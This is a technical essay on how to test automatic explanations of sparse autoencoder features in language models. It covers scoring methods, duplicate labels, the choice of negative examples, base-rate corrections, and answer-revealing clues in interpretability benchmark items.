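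But embedding scoring compares whole texts, so it can miss a feature that depends on a single word. One feature in Gemma 2 9B fires on "plus", and its explanation mentions logical operators and conjunctions. The explanation scored 0.73 on simulation but 0.43 on embedding, because the feature also fires in sentences that aren't about logic, such as one that begins "Plus my potato bread". Another explanation, about words that indicate movement or progression, scored 0.74 on embedding but 0.04 on simulation. The activating passages mostly mentioned motion, but the simulating judge picked the wrong words in them. Across 800 explanations, embedding scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with detection scores and 0.28 with simulation scores. On a smaller set, their correlation with human ratings was 0.32. Paulo and colleagues suggest using embedding scoring to separate bad explanations from good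 ones quickly, which seems reasonable.

An AUC also says little about whether a search would succeed in a large pool. Let q be the probability that a random wrong candidate ranks above the right one. In a pool of n candidates with one right answer, the expected rank of the right answer is

1 + (n − 1)q

For embedding scoring, q is 1 − AUC. With an AUC of 0.68, a single positive among 9,999 negatives would have an expected rank of about 3,200, and with an AUC of 0.99 its expected rank would still be about 101.

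Average precision is more informative than AUC here because it gives more weight to the top of the list. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) compared ways of locating one model's features in another and used each to rank texts. On GPT-2, two methods had similar AUCs of 0.79 and 0.82, but their average precision was 0.19 and 0.36.

### From examples to an explanation

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, tested people in the same direction as the medical study. Their program uses short phrases, such as "Enhance response completeness", to describe what a language model has learned to do during training. To illustrate a phrase, the program selects sample trajectories, each consisting of a prompt and the responses that successive versions of the model gave to it. The trajectories are the explanation being tested,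 and participants must find the phrase they illustrate.

Twenty crowdworkers made 400 judgments, each time viewing four trajectories and choosing one of four descriptions, so chance accuracy was 25%. They were right 39.9% of the time when the program had selected the trajectories and 25.5% of the time when the trajectories were random. The selection clearly helped, but not by much. If participants guessed evenly among the four descriptions whenever they didn't recognise the objective, they recognised it in only (39.9 − 25)/75, or about 20%, of cases with selected trajectories.

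GPT-4o-mini wrote the three wrong descriptions (the distractors) for each item. Its prompt contained the trajectories and the right answer, with instructions to write phrases of three to eight words that began with a verb, like the right answer. Each distractor had to be unrelated to the right answer and plausibly describe one response, but not the pattern across all of them.

Unrelated distractors probably made the test easier than choosing between real alternatives. In one run, the program found that the same model had learned both to "increase response length and verbosity" and to give more specific and clearer practical advice. Developers would want to tell those two apart, but the test did not require it. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the distractors to suit the trajectories, so selected and random trajectories probably came with different wrong answers, which may explain some of the 14-point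 difference between conditions.

Wesp and colleagues used real descriptions of other features as distractors, which is closer to how people use a catalogue of explanations. But a feature's score then depends partly on the other explanations in the catalogue. If another feature has a vague description that fits almost any abdominal scan, the judge may prefer it to the right one. Rewriting the vague description could then raise the first feature's score, even though its own explanation hasn't changed.

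### From an explanation to a feature

Puri and colleagues also searched for features by description. For each description of a feature in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, they generated matching texts. They ran the texts through a different model, Gemma 2 2B, recorded which of its SAE features activated, and translated the result into a ranking of the Llama features. Ranking the pool of 454 features at random would give an expected mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of 0.015. The best translation method had an MRR of 0.97, which means that the right feature came first at least about 94% of the time.

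This near-perfect result mostly reflects the translation method. With the same SAE and features, the other four methods scored between 0.03 and 0.80. The team also filtered the features for reliability beforehand, so the result does not measure how often an ordinary explanation leads to its feature.

Duplicate explanations limit what any search method can do. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, measured how common they are in a public set of 722 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M. An expert had given each feature a short label, usually of three words or fewer. There were only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1% of the features shared theirs with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features. (The published counts are slightly inconsistent, since the two models' lists had 470 and 277 entries and McCann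 mentions removing only one duplicate.)

McCann expresses the overlap in bits. Singling out one of N equally likely features takes log₂N bits, the number of perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions needed to find it. If a label applies to c features, a reader who knows the label still needs log₂c bits. The average label therefore supplies

log₂N − (1/N) Σ c log₂c

bits, where the sum runs over the distinct labels. For the 722 features, the total is 9.50 bits, of which the labels supply 6.65, or 70%. The remaining 2.85 bits leave as much uncertainty as a choice among about seven equally likely features. "Plural nouns" alone accounts for about a third of the shortfall.

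Top-1 accuracy has a much lower ceiling than 70%. Suppose a tester asks about each of the 722 features once, showing the judge only the label. Because 101 features share the label "plural nouns", the judge gets that question 101 times. If it breaks the tie at random, it has a 1/101 chance each time, so on average it is right once. Likewise, a label shared by c features gives at most one right answer on average. With 235 distinct labels, expected top-1 accuracy therefore cannot exceed 235/722, or about 33%.

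A better judge could not exceed this ceiling, even with full access to the network, because the question doesn't indicate which of the 101 features is the correct answer. Allowing a longer list of answers raises the ceiling. Ten labels apply to more than ten features each, 281 features in total. For each of these labels, a list of ten can include the correct feature for at most ten of the questions. The other 441 features can all be included, so the ceiling for recall at 10 is (441 + 100)/722, or 75%.

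These percentages may not hold for SAE features in general. Most of the common labels in this set are about whether nouns and verbs are singular or plural, so a random sample of features would probably have fewer duplicates. McCann expects labels written by language models to overlap more than labels written by people, but did not test this.

### Is a shared label a bad label?

Detection scores don't show whether features share a label, because each item tests only one feature. As McCann points out, two features with the same label that activate on the same texts must get the same detection score. But if the label is accurate for both, it is not obvious that anything is wrong.

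Whether a shared label is a problem depends on what the label is for. "Plural nouns" may be enough for someone who wants to know what a feature responds to. Someone who reads that a model uses "the plural nouns feature" to choose a verb needs to know which of the 101 features it is, but its layer and index number would identify it without a better explanation. The 101 features come from 18 different places in the two models, and 60 of the 106 labels that apply to more than one feature span at least two layers. A network may well represent the same property at several stages of its computation, in which case identical explanations of those features would be correct. McCann accepts that some shared labels are harmless in this way.

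In other cases the label leaves out an important detail. According to the annotator's notes, some of the "plural nouns" features activate in algebra, some in scientific writing and some in several languages. Adding those details would make the explanations more accurate and easier to tell apart.

The choice of explainer also matters. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often features with dissimilar directions received similar explanations, using 2,000 features from Llama 3.1 8B. The rate was 15.9% for the default explanations on Neuronpedia, a public website of features, 6.7% for explanations by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 3.7% for explanations by the paper's own model, which was trained for the task. For example, Neuronpedia described one feature as technical terms related to web development and another as technical terms related to databases. The trained model described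 the first as HTML and CSS elements and the second as code for filling and updating databases. It did give similar explanations to a feature for "has" and one for "have", but their directions are close, so the similarity seems justified.

Distinctive labels are not necessarily informative. Adding a serial number to every label in McCann's set would raise the total to the full 9.50 bits and top-1 accuracy to 100%, but would tell readers nothing more about what the features do. McCann's simplest correction, which divides an explanation's detection score by the number of features that share its wording, also rewards superficial differences in wording. It would divide the score of "plural nouns" by 101, but changing one copy to "nouns in the plural" would restore that feature's full score.

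A fairer test is whether the features activate on different texts, since no description of when they activate could separate features that activate on the same ones. If the texts differ, a better explanation might separate the features. McCann proposes checking this with a pairwise score against neighbouring features, which the next section covers.

### How the pool changes the score

The table shows the best a judge could do on one of the "plural nouns" features, given only that label and a pool of labelled features from McCann's set.

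| Pool | Chance | Highest possible top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The feature and four with other labels | 20% | 100% |
| The feature and four random ones from the set | 20% | 76% |
| The feature and four others labelled "plural nouns" | 20% | 20% |
| All 722 features | 0.14% | 1% |
| All 722, where any "plural nouns" feature counts as right | 14% | 100% |

The first three pools have the same size and chance level, but their ceilings range from 20% to 100%. The ceiling in the second row is 76% because there is a 45% chance that at least one of four random distractors shares the target's label.

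Even without duplicates, a larger pool makes the mean rank look worse when the judge is just as accurate, because each extra candidate is another chance for a mistake. In the medical study, the right description had a mean rank of 1.26 for DINOv3, so an average of 0.26 of the four distractors, or 6.5%, ranked above it. If Wesp and colleagues had used 1,000 descriptions drawn in the same way, and the judge had compared each pair as before, the expected rank would have been 1 + 999 × 0.065, or about 66. For BiomedParse it would have been about 121.

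Top-1 accuracy is harder to extrapolate, because it depends on whether the mistakes are spread evenly over the features. If each distractor had an independent 6.5% chance of beating the right description, top-1 accuracy among five would be 0.935⁴, or 76%. The actual figure was 83%, so the mistakes must be concentrated on some of the features. Those features would do very badly in a large pool, while the rest might still come first. (A later section uses d-prime to relate accuracy to the number of alternatives.)

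Top-1 accuracy of 80% could be excellent or unremarkable, depending on the pool and the scoring. Readers need to know how many candidates were in the pool, whether they came from one layer or several, how the tester chose them, and whether a near-duplicate of the right answer counted as a mistake. For an explanation meant to help people find features within one SAE, the natural pool is every feature in that SAE, with credit for any feature that behaves the same way as the target. If that pool is too large to test, a smaller one should include the target's closest neighbours, since a random sample from an SAE with tens of thousands of features will usually miss them.

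## Choosing positive and negative examples

In a detection test, the negatives determine which mistakes can lower the score. For example, suppose a feature fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A judge using the explanation "any 'stop'" is right almost every time when the negatives are random passages, but only half the time when every negative contains the word. The positives determine how much of the feature's behaviour the explanation has to cover.

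### Positives

Positive examples should be passages that the explainer was not given. An explainer given five passages about telephone calls might write "people who won't stop calling", which fits those five and little else. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses separate sets of articles for writing explanations and for testing them, with about 500,000 tokens in each set. Splitting by article is safer than splitting by passage because two passages from one article often share a subject and some phrases.

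A tester can draw positive examples from only the strongest activations or from the whole range. One feature that Paulo and colleagues studied responds to "buffer". An explanation generated from only the strongest activations described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. An explanation generated from the whole range also included colloquial words such as "buff" and the name "Buffy". When the test used positives from every decile of activation strength, the narrow explanation scored 0.74 in detection and the wider one 0.93. The team points out that a test on the strongest activations alone would hide such differences.

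Including weak activations can also make an explanation worse. For a feature about food and leftovers, an explainer given examples from the whole activation range produced a vague description of words near prepositions and articles. That description scored 0.54, compared with 0.89 for the one produced from the strongest activations. So the best examples for the explainer vary from feature to feature, but the test should cover the whole range.

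Taking the same number of positives from each decile gives roughly the same mix as a random sample of activating passages, and it guarantees that even a small test includes both weak and strong activations. It also lets the tester report the hit rate by activation strength. In a later post about using explanations to predict activations, EleutherAI reported a balanced accuracy of 76% for its explanations but noted that accuracy could fall below 40% for weaker activations.

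In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) test how well an explanation predicts the strength of a feature's activation. They sort documents into bins by activation strength, with one extra bin for documents on which the feature is inactive. A judge then predicts the bin of each of 50 documents, and the score is the rank correlation between predicted and true bins. However, if there are many bins, inactive documents are a small part of the test, so an explanation that is too broad lowers the score only slightly.

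Rare features may not have enough positives. Paulo and colleagues show the explainer 40 activating passages and test on 100 more, so a feature needs at least 140. In their sample of 10 million tokens, about 30% of the features in an SAE with 131,000 units activated no more than 200 times, and 15% never activated. If the tester drops features with too few positives, the average score covers only the more common ones.

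### Six kinds of negative

An explanation can be too broad in more than one way. For the "stop" feature, "any 'stop'" has the right word but omits the context, while "carrying on with something" has roughly the right meaning but omits the word. The table shows how a judge who follows each explanation exactly would respond to six kinds of negative, all of which the judge should reject.

| Kind of negative | Example | "any 'stop'" | "carrying on with something" | "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" |
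|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passage | The soup serves four people. | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Passage that activates some other feature | The court dismissed the appeal. | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Same word, feature silent | We met at the bus stop. | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Close in meaning | She won't quit the band. | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Passage that activates a neighbouring feature | He told them to stop shouting. | accepts | rejects | rejects |
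| Minimal pair with "He won't stop calling" | He may stop calling. | accepts | rejects | rejects |

Negative examples are usually random passages. van der Ben and colleagues, for example, use ten per feature. As with the random passages in simulation scoring, ten will rarely include a "stop". If "stop" makes up one token in 10,000, even 100 passages of 32 tokens have only a 27% chance of containing one. A single false alarm among 100 negatives also lowers balanced accuracy by only half a point. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that random negatives cannot show whether a feature fires on a word in general or only in a certain context. Random negatives do expose explanations that fit almost any text, such as "common function words".

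A random passage may also have no clear pattern in it, and a judge could learn to reject passages for that reason. Centring each negative on a strong activation of some other feature removes this difference. In their protein study, Jedryszek and Crook take each negative from around the peak activation of a different feature, in a protein that supplied none of the target feature's examples. For the "stop" feature, though, such negatives are hardly better than random ones, because a feature picked at random rarely has anything to do with "stop".

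### Negatives that share the word

To find negatives of the "bus stop" kind, a tester lists the tokens on which the feature activates, searches the corpus for other occurrences of them, and keeps those on which the feature does not activate. The search is a simple text match, so it takes much less compute than asking a language model to find or write examples.

Jedryszek and Crook's study shows how much these negatives can matter. Amino acids are to protein sequences what words are to text, and the researchers could check exactly how often each feature fires on its preferred amino acid. Of the 17 features that passed their intruder test, ten fire on their amino acid only in particular contexts. One of these, which prefers histidine, fires on only about 0.3% of the histidines in the corpus. Most of its activity is in a short motif, histidine followed by arginine and aspartate, that occurs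 in a family of enzymes. The explanation "fires on histidine" is therefore too broad in the same way as "any 'stop'".

The researchers calculated the simulation score that such broad explanations would get from a perfect judge, which predicts 1 on every occurrence of the preferred amino acid and 0 everywhere else. For the ten context-dependent features, the median correlation was 0.08 on random stretches of protein and 0.47 on the usual mixture of five top-activating and five random stretches. The features and explanations were the same in both cases, and a fixed rule replaced the explainer and the judge, so the whole difference comes from the choice of passages.

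The intruder test in the same study had a similar weakness. Three simple rules did about as well as the judge, which scored 34.3%. The rule described earlier, which compared only the marked amino acids, scored 36.3%. Of two cruder rules, one sorted the amino acids into nine chemical classes and scored 35.1%, and the other looked for the stretch that lacked the most common amino acid and scored 32.6%.

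In 150 trials, the intruder happened to have the same most common marked amino acid as the other four examples. The judge was right in 15.3% of these, compared with 34.6% of the other trials for the same features. Chance is 20%, so there is no sign that the judge could use context once the amino acids matched. The prompt had told the judge to begin with the identity of the amino acids, and Jedryszek and Crook think this probably made it rely on them more.

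They also tested written descriptions of the 17 features against databases of known protein sites, this time with comparisons matched by amino acid. The histidine feature's motif was 4,516 times as common where the feature fires as it was across all amino acids, and 114 times as common as it was across other histidines, which is still a strong result. Some other claims depended much more on the comparison. One description said that a feature fires on glycine in loop regions, but the ratio fell from 1.85 to 1.13 when the researchers compared only glycines, because glycine is common in loops anyway. With matched comparisons, 11 of the 16 claims about context that they could test held up.

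### Negatives close in meaning

An embedding model can find non-activating passages that resemble the positives. Paulo and colleagues' delphi, a software library for explaining and scoring features, has a documented option for this. It embeds the activating and non-activating passages, builds a search index, and picks the non-activating passages most similar to the positives.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, also use similarity to find close negative sentences. They argue that automatic explanations tend to be too broad and that close negatives are better at proving such explanations wrong. They report that this test exposes biases in existing methods. They combine it with a new way of writing explanations, in which an explainer refines a multi-part description step by step, so that a feature with several meanings need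 not be described in a single phrase.

Close negatives are useful for testing explanations that are too broad in meaning. They may not help with a feature that depends on one word, because an embedding model compares whole passages. For "He won't stop calling", the closest passages that don't activate the feature are likely to be about persistence or unwanted telephone calls, and "We met at the bus stop" may rank much lower. A judge given the explanation "any 'stop'" would then correctly reject most of the close negatives. Testers therefore also need negatives that contain the same word.

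### Neighbouring features

A large SAE often has several specific features where a smaller one has a single general feature, which is called feature splitting. For example, one feature might fire on "stop" in refusals and another on "stop" in commands. A good explanation of either feature should distinguish it from the other, so passages that activate the second are natural negative examples for the first.

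In 2024, EleutherAI tested explanations against negatives drawn from similar features, a method it called neighbour scoring. Each SAE feature has a decoder direction, which is what the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active. EleutherAI found the ten features whose decoder directions had the highest cosine similarity to the target's, and used the top ten activating passages of each as negatives in a detection test. Balanced accuracy fell from over 80% to about chance, then rose again when the negatives came from more distant neighbours.

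The researchers concluded that the explanations were not precise enough to separate similar contexts, but noted that the judge was not entirely at fault. Similar features often activate on the same passages, and the test did not remove these passages from the negatives. Some "negatives" were therefore positives, and a judge with a perfect explanation would have been marked wrong for accepting them.

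A short calculation shows how far this could explain the result. Let h be the hit rate, f the false-alarm rate on passages that really are silent, and a the share of supposed negatives on which the feature activates. If the judge accepts these mislabelled passages as often as it accepts other positives, the measured false-alarm rate is

(1 − a)f + ah

With a perfect explanation (h = 1 and f = 0), balanced accuracy is still 75% when half the negatives are mislabelled, and it falls to 50% only when all of them are. With an imperfect explanation, a score of exactly 50% means the measured false-alarm rate equals h, so f must also equal h unless a is 1. Co-occurrence alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop, though it could explain much of it, since EleutherAI described accuracy only as roughly random.

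The remedy is to keep only passages on which the neighbour fires and the target does not. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* describes a test that does this. For each feature, the test uses up to 50 positives from across the range of activation strengths, 50 random passages on which the feature is inactive, and up to 50 passages on which it is inactive but a feature with a similar decoder direction fires. Two language models each write explanations, and each judges the other's.

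### McCann's discrimination score

The previous section described McCann's count of shared labels. McCann also proposes a score based entirely on neighbours. The procedure for a feature f with explanation E is as follows.

1. Record which texts in a reference corpus activate each feature.
2. Find the k features most similar to f by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of texts that activate both features divided by the number that activate at least one.
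3. For each neighbour g, draw m pairs of texts. In each pair, t⁺ activates f but not g, and t⁻ activates g but not f.
4. Show the judge E with each text, and record the probability J that it gives for the feature activating.
5. Count the share of pairs in which t⁺ gets the higher probability, and average over the neighbours.

In symbols, the score is

S(f) = (1/k) Σ P[J(t⁺, E) > J(t⁻, E)]

where the sum runs over the k neighbours. Suppose the "stop" feature has two neighbours. One fires on "stop" at the end of a clause, and the other on verbs after "won't". For the first neighbour, a pair might be "He won't stop calling" and "We met at the bus stop". A judge using "any 'stop'" has no basis for choosing and is right half the time. For the second, a pair might be "Please don't stop singing" and "The door won't open", and the judge is always right. The score is the average of 0.5 and 1, or 0.75,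 while the exact explanation scores 1.

Requiring only one of the two features to fire solves EleutherAI's co-occurrence problem. It also makes the score different from tests with close negatives, because each negative is meant to separate the target from one particular feature. But McCann did not run the score with a judge, so there are no results on how well it works.

Jaccard similarity picks out features that fire on the same texts, so it can miss the neighbours that matter most. If feature f fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" and feature g fires on every other "stop", they rarely fire together. Their Jaccard similarity is therefore close to zero, although only a precise explanation could separate them. Decoder directions might find this neighbour. If g instead fires on every "stop", no text activates f without g, so the tester cannot form any pairs. The formula also gives a judge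 0 for a pair when it assigns both texts the same probability, where McCann expects about 0.5. Counting a tie as half a correct answer would fix this.

Compute should not be a major obstacle. McCann estimates that using eight neighbours with four pairs each would take roughly 32 times as much compute as a single detection score, but McCann seems to be comparing this with a single question to the judge. The method would require 64 judgments, fewer than the 200 per feature in Paulo and colleagues' detection test.

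### Written counterexamples

When a corpus lacks the passage a tester needs, a person or a language model can write one. In a minimal pair, such as "He won't stop calling" and "He may stop calling", the texts differ only in the detail being tested, so the judge can use little else to tell them apart. EleutherAI suggested generating such pairs automatically, either by replacing the activating word with a synonym that does not activate the feature or by having a language model rewrite the context around the activating word. It also warned that language models are poor at writing texts that almost contain a concept.

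Another way to find counterexamples is to have a model write texts that fit the explanation, then check whether they activate the feature. Any text that doesn't is a counterexample. EleutherAI had a model write ten texts for each of 300 explanations and found that a significant fraction of the explanations did not lead to texts that activated the feature. This method can miss errors, though. If the explanation is "any 'stop'" but the feature activates only on "don't stop", the model might happen to write only sentences with "don't stop", all of which would activate the feature.

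Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, use written counterexamples to test features that seem to represent reasoning. They insert tokens into texts to check whether surface cues are enough to activate a feature, and use a language model to search for counterexamples. A later version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, describes rewritten reasoning texts that suppress a feature, although the original texts activated it most strongly. The researchers conclude that, in the settings they studied, SAE features can follow simple patterns that merely accompany reasoning. In such cases, the label "fires on reasoning" is both too broad and too narrow, and only a test with both kinds of counterexample would reveal both errors.

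Some counterexamples are so close to the positives that no reasonable explanation could exclude them. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activate a feature, without any explanation, and had it write ten similar ones. They measured how many of the new texts activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with explanations that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that activated on at most a fifth.

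Human raters compared 62 of the texts that had failed to activate a feature with texts that did activate it, and judged 79% of the non-activating texts "indistinguishable" from the activating ones. They judged 83% of 24 genuine positives the same way. If people cannot see a difference, an explanation that wrongly predicts activation on such a text is better evidence of a gap in the feature than of a bad explanation.

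One known cause of such gaps is feature absorption. Tian and colleagues give the example of a general mathematics feature that doesn't fire on algebra because a more specific algebra feature fires instead. The explanation "mathematics" will then produce false alarms on algebra passages. It is wrong as a prediction of when the feature fires, and "mathematics except algebra" would be better. But a tester who sees only the low score could easily conclude that the feature has nothing to do with mathematics. Reading a few of the false alarms before rejecting an explanation can help avoid this mistake.

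### Checking that negatives are silent

The more a negative resembles the positives, the more likely the feature is to activate on it. The tester should therefore run every negative through the network and check the feature's activation on every token the judge will see. Negatives written for the test need the same check, since their writer can only guess what will activate the feature.

Jedryszek and Crook measured how often their intruders failed this check. They had ensured only that each intruder came from a protein that supplied none of the target feature's examples. The target feature fired somewhere in the intruder in 329 of 5,640 trials, or 5.8%. Removing those trials barely changed the judge's average accuracy, from 34.3% to 34.0%. But the errors were concentrated in features that fire often. One feature had a mislabelled intruder in 22 of its 24 trials, so its individual score meant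 very little.

The tester also has to decide how to classify weak activations. Jedryszek and Crook count a feature as firing when its activation reaches 60% of its maximum. One feature that prefers the amino acid glutamine fires on 0.8% of glutamines at that threshold, but on half of them if the threshold is 15%. Many of the glutamines that count as negatives at 60% are therefore weak positives at 15%. For SAE features, the simplest policy is to require an activation of exactly zero for negatives. If that leaves too few negatives, the tester can set a low cutoff for negatives and a higher one for positives, leave out the passages in between, and report both cutoffs.

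Cutting passages short can also make labels wrong. Tian and colleagues kept ten tokens on each side of the activating token and found that many features no longer activated on the shortened examples. They removed features that failed to activate on more than a tenth of these examples, along with features that had too few examples. Together, the two filters excluded between 51% and 79% of the features in the large SAEs in the study. A tester who wants to keep features that fail on shortened examples can use longer passages, so that the judge can see whatever the feature was responding to.

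### Base rates

A test usually has about as many negatives as positives, but in ordinary text almost every passage is a negative. If π is the share of texts that activate the feature, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, then precision in ordinary text is

πh / [πh + (1 − π)f]

Suppose one text in 10,000 activates the feature, and a judge using the explanation has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Its balanced accuracy is 92.5%, and in a test with equal numbers of positives and negatives, its precision would be about 95%. But in ten million ordinary texts, it would correctly accept 900 of the 1,000 positives and wrongly accept 499,950 of the 9,999,000 negatives, so its precision would be about 0.2%. To reach even 50% precision in ordinary text with the same hit rate, its false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 11,000.

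EleutherAI ran into this problem when it tried to use explanations to predict which features are active on a token. In the SAE it used, about 50 of 131,000 features are active at a time. For each passage, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B about all the active features and 1,000 randomly chosen inactive ones. The model identified 42% of the active features and correctly rejected more than 90% of the inactive ones.

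With 50 active and 1,000 inactive features, those rates give about 21 hits and 100 false alarms, for a precision of 17%. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, would be about 0.25, close to the 0.24 that EleutherAI reported. If the model had judged all 131,000 features at the same rates, it would have produced about 13,000 false alarms, lowering precision to 0.16% and F1 to about 0.003. The post concludes that the model would need to reject at least 99.9% of inactive features. Even then, false alarms would outnumber hits by about six to one.

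### Reweighting the results

A test with several kinds of negative can still estimate precision in ordinary text if the tester knows how common each kind is. The tester measures the share of each kind that the judge accepts, then multiplies it by the number of such passages in the corpus.

The "stop" feature is again the example, with passages of 32 tokens. If "stop" makes up one token in 10,000 and one "stop" in ten follows "don't" or "won't", a million passages contain about 320 positives and 2,880 passages where "stop" follows neither word. The table gives invented results for a test with 100 passages of each kind.

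| | Positives | Other uses of "stop" | All other passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number per million | 320 | 2,880 | 996,800 |
| Share accepted with "any 'stop'" | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Share accepted with the exact explanation | 95% | 5% | 0% |

Without reweighting, the precision of "any 'stop'" is 50%, because the judge accepts 100 positives and 100 negatives. Reweighting lowers it to 320/(320 + 2,880), or 10%. For the exact explanation, precision falls from 95% to 304/(304 + 144), or 68%.

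These estimates depend heavily on the zeros in the last column. If the judge wrongly accepted 0.1% of the remaining passages, it would add about 1,000 false alarms per million, and precision would drop to 21% for the exact explanation and 8% for the broad one. A test with 100 random negatives would probably miss this error rate, since nine times in ten it would show no false alarms. Estimating precision in ordinary text therefore takes thousands of random negatives, but a hundred same-word negatives are enough to show that "any 'stop'" is wrong.

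Reweighting also requires kinds of examples that do not overlap and that the tester can count. The tester can easily count passages that share a word, and can count passages close in meaning by applying a similarity cutoff to the whole corpus. However, "the 50 nearest passages" do not make up a fixed share of ordinary text. Counterexamples written for the test have no natural frequency, so they can show that an explanation is wrong but cannot help estimate its precision.

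Testers should report the false-alarm rate separately for each kind of negative, because a single average depends on the mix. A judge that accepts any text containing "stop" correctly rejects 90% of the negatives if nine in ten are random and the rest contain "stop", but only 50% if the two kinds are equally common. Separate rates also help testers fix the explanation. Many false alarms on negatives containing the same word mean that the explanation needs more detail about the context, while many on negatives close in meaning suggest that it should include the specific word.

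## Clues in the items that give away the answer

Well-chosen negatives are of little use if a judge can identify them by something other than their content. Suppose a fuzzing test has one marked word in each positive and three in each negative. A judge can get every item right by counting the marks, without reading the explanation.

### Answering from half the question

Benchmarks for natural language inference had the same problem. In this task, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. To build SNLI, a large dataset of such pairs, crowdworkers read image captions and wrote one hypothesis of each kind for each caption.

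Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67% of the SNLI test items correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. The crowdworkers who wrote the hypotheses often contradicted a caption by using "nobody" or "no", and often wrote an implied sentence by replacing a specific word such as "dog" with "animal". Length was also a clue, because half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens were neither implied nor contradicted.

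*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) tested a similar classifier on ten datasets. On six of them, the classifier clearly did better than always guessing the most common label. On one of those six, it scored 86.6%, while the best published system, which read both sentences, had scored 80.6%.

Multiple-choice benchmarks have similar clues. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model to pick the right answer without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, where chance is 25%. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, for which GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong answers, where chance is 10%.

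In a discrimination test, the explanation corresponds to the premise or the question, and the passage corresponds to the hypothesis or the choices. The equivalent check measures how well a rule does without the explanation.

### The number of marks

Chen ran this check on public interpretability data in October 2026. In this study, an explanation-free rule uses only how the tester built an item, such as which tokens are marked or where they are in the passage. It doesn't read the words, so it is even more limited than the amino-acid rules in the protein study.

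The main data came from Neuronpedia, which stores the results of past fuzzing tests. Chen took 1,001 runs covering 500 random features of GPT-2 small. A typical run has 20 positives and five negatives, each 17 tokens long. Almost all the judges were Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B. Neuronpedia kept the judges' answers but not the marks, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the scoring code.

Neuronpedia describes the negatives as having random tokens highlighted in the same proportion as the positives, but the code works slightly differently. In a positive, it marks each token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that passage. In each negative, it marks as many tokens as the average number with any activation in the run's positives, rounded up. If each positive has three active tokens, with activations of 10, 2 and 1, each positive gets one mark and each negative gets three.

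The code also resets its random number generator to the same seed before marking each negative, so the "random" marks are in the same places in every negative of a run.

| Answer yes if... | What the rule needs | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| the number of marks differs from the number in the negatives | the number of marks in that run's negatives | 0.969 |
| the centre token has a mark | the position of the centre token | 0.979 |
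| the marks form one unbroken stretch | only the item's own marks | 0.924 |
| the item has fewer marks than the most heavily marked item in the run | the marks on all the run's items, without labels | 0.905 |
| *Stored model judges, for comparison* | *the explanation and the marked passages* | *0.838* |

The count rule in the first row has an unfair advantage because it uses the number of marks in the negatives, which judges aren't told. The last two rules don't use that information. Chen devised them after seeing the first results, then tested them on 500 new features, where they scored 0.913 and 0.902 against 0.844 for the judges. Another rule that doesn't use it classified an item as positive when its number of marks differed from the most common number in the run. That rule scored only 0.173, because most items are positives and so the most common number was usually theirs.

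Newer runs on Neuronpedia use passages of 127 tokens, but the count clue remains. On 27 runs for 12 features of Gemma 2 2B, the count rule scored 0.981 and the judges scored 0.794. The current version of delphi, the library Neuronpedia's scoring code is based on, also puts a mark at the same position in every negative.

### The most that marks can reveal

A tester can calculate the best score that any rule could get from a given clue, without having to think of the rule. The calculation uses the total variation distance, which measures how much two distributions differ. If p₊(s) is the share of positives with s marks and p₋(s) is the share of negatives with s marks, then

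TV = ½ Σ |p₊(s) − p₋(s)|

and no rule that uses only the number of marks can have a balanced accuracy above

½ (1 + TV)

If a rule classifies an item as positive when its mark count is in a chosen set, its balanced accuracy is ½ (1 + hit rate − false-alarm rate). The difference between the two rates is greatest when the set contains exactly the counts that are more common among positives than negatives, and it then equals the total variation distance (TV) between the two groups' count distributions.

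The table applies the formula to one invented set of positives and three ways of marking the negatives.

| Number of marks | Positives | Negatives A: mostly more marks | Negatives B: always three | Negatives C: same as positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| 3 | 10% | 60% | 100% | 10% |
| Total variation | | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Highest balanced accuracy | | 75% | 95% | 50% |

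For negatives A, the best rule accepts items with one mark. It accepts 60% of positives and rejects 90% of negatives, which averages 75%. Negatives B are like those on Neuronpedia, where all the negatives in a run have the same number of marks. The count rule's average of 0.969 on Neuronpedia implies an average total variation of at least 0.94.

The same formula works for other properties of the marks, including their exact positions, but it can exaggerate the problem when there are few items. If all 25 items in a run have different sets of marked positions, the observed total variation is 1 even if the tester placed every mark at random. The bound is therefore most useful for simple properties such as the count, or when many items are pooled.

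### The peak's place in the window

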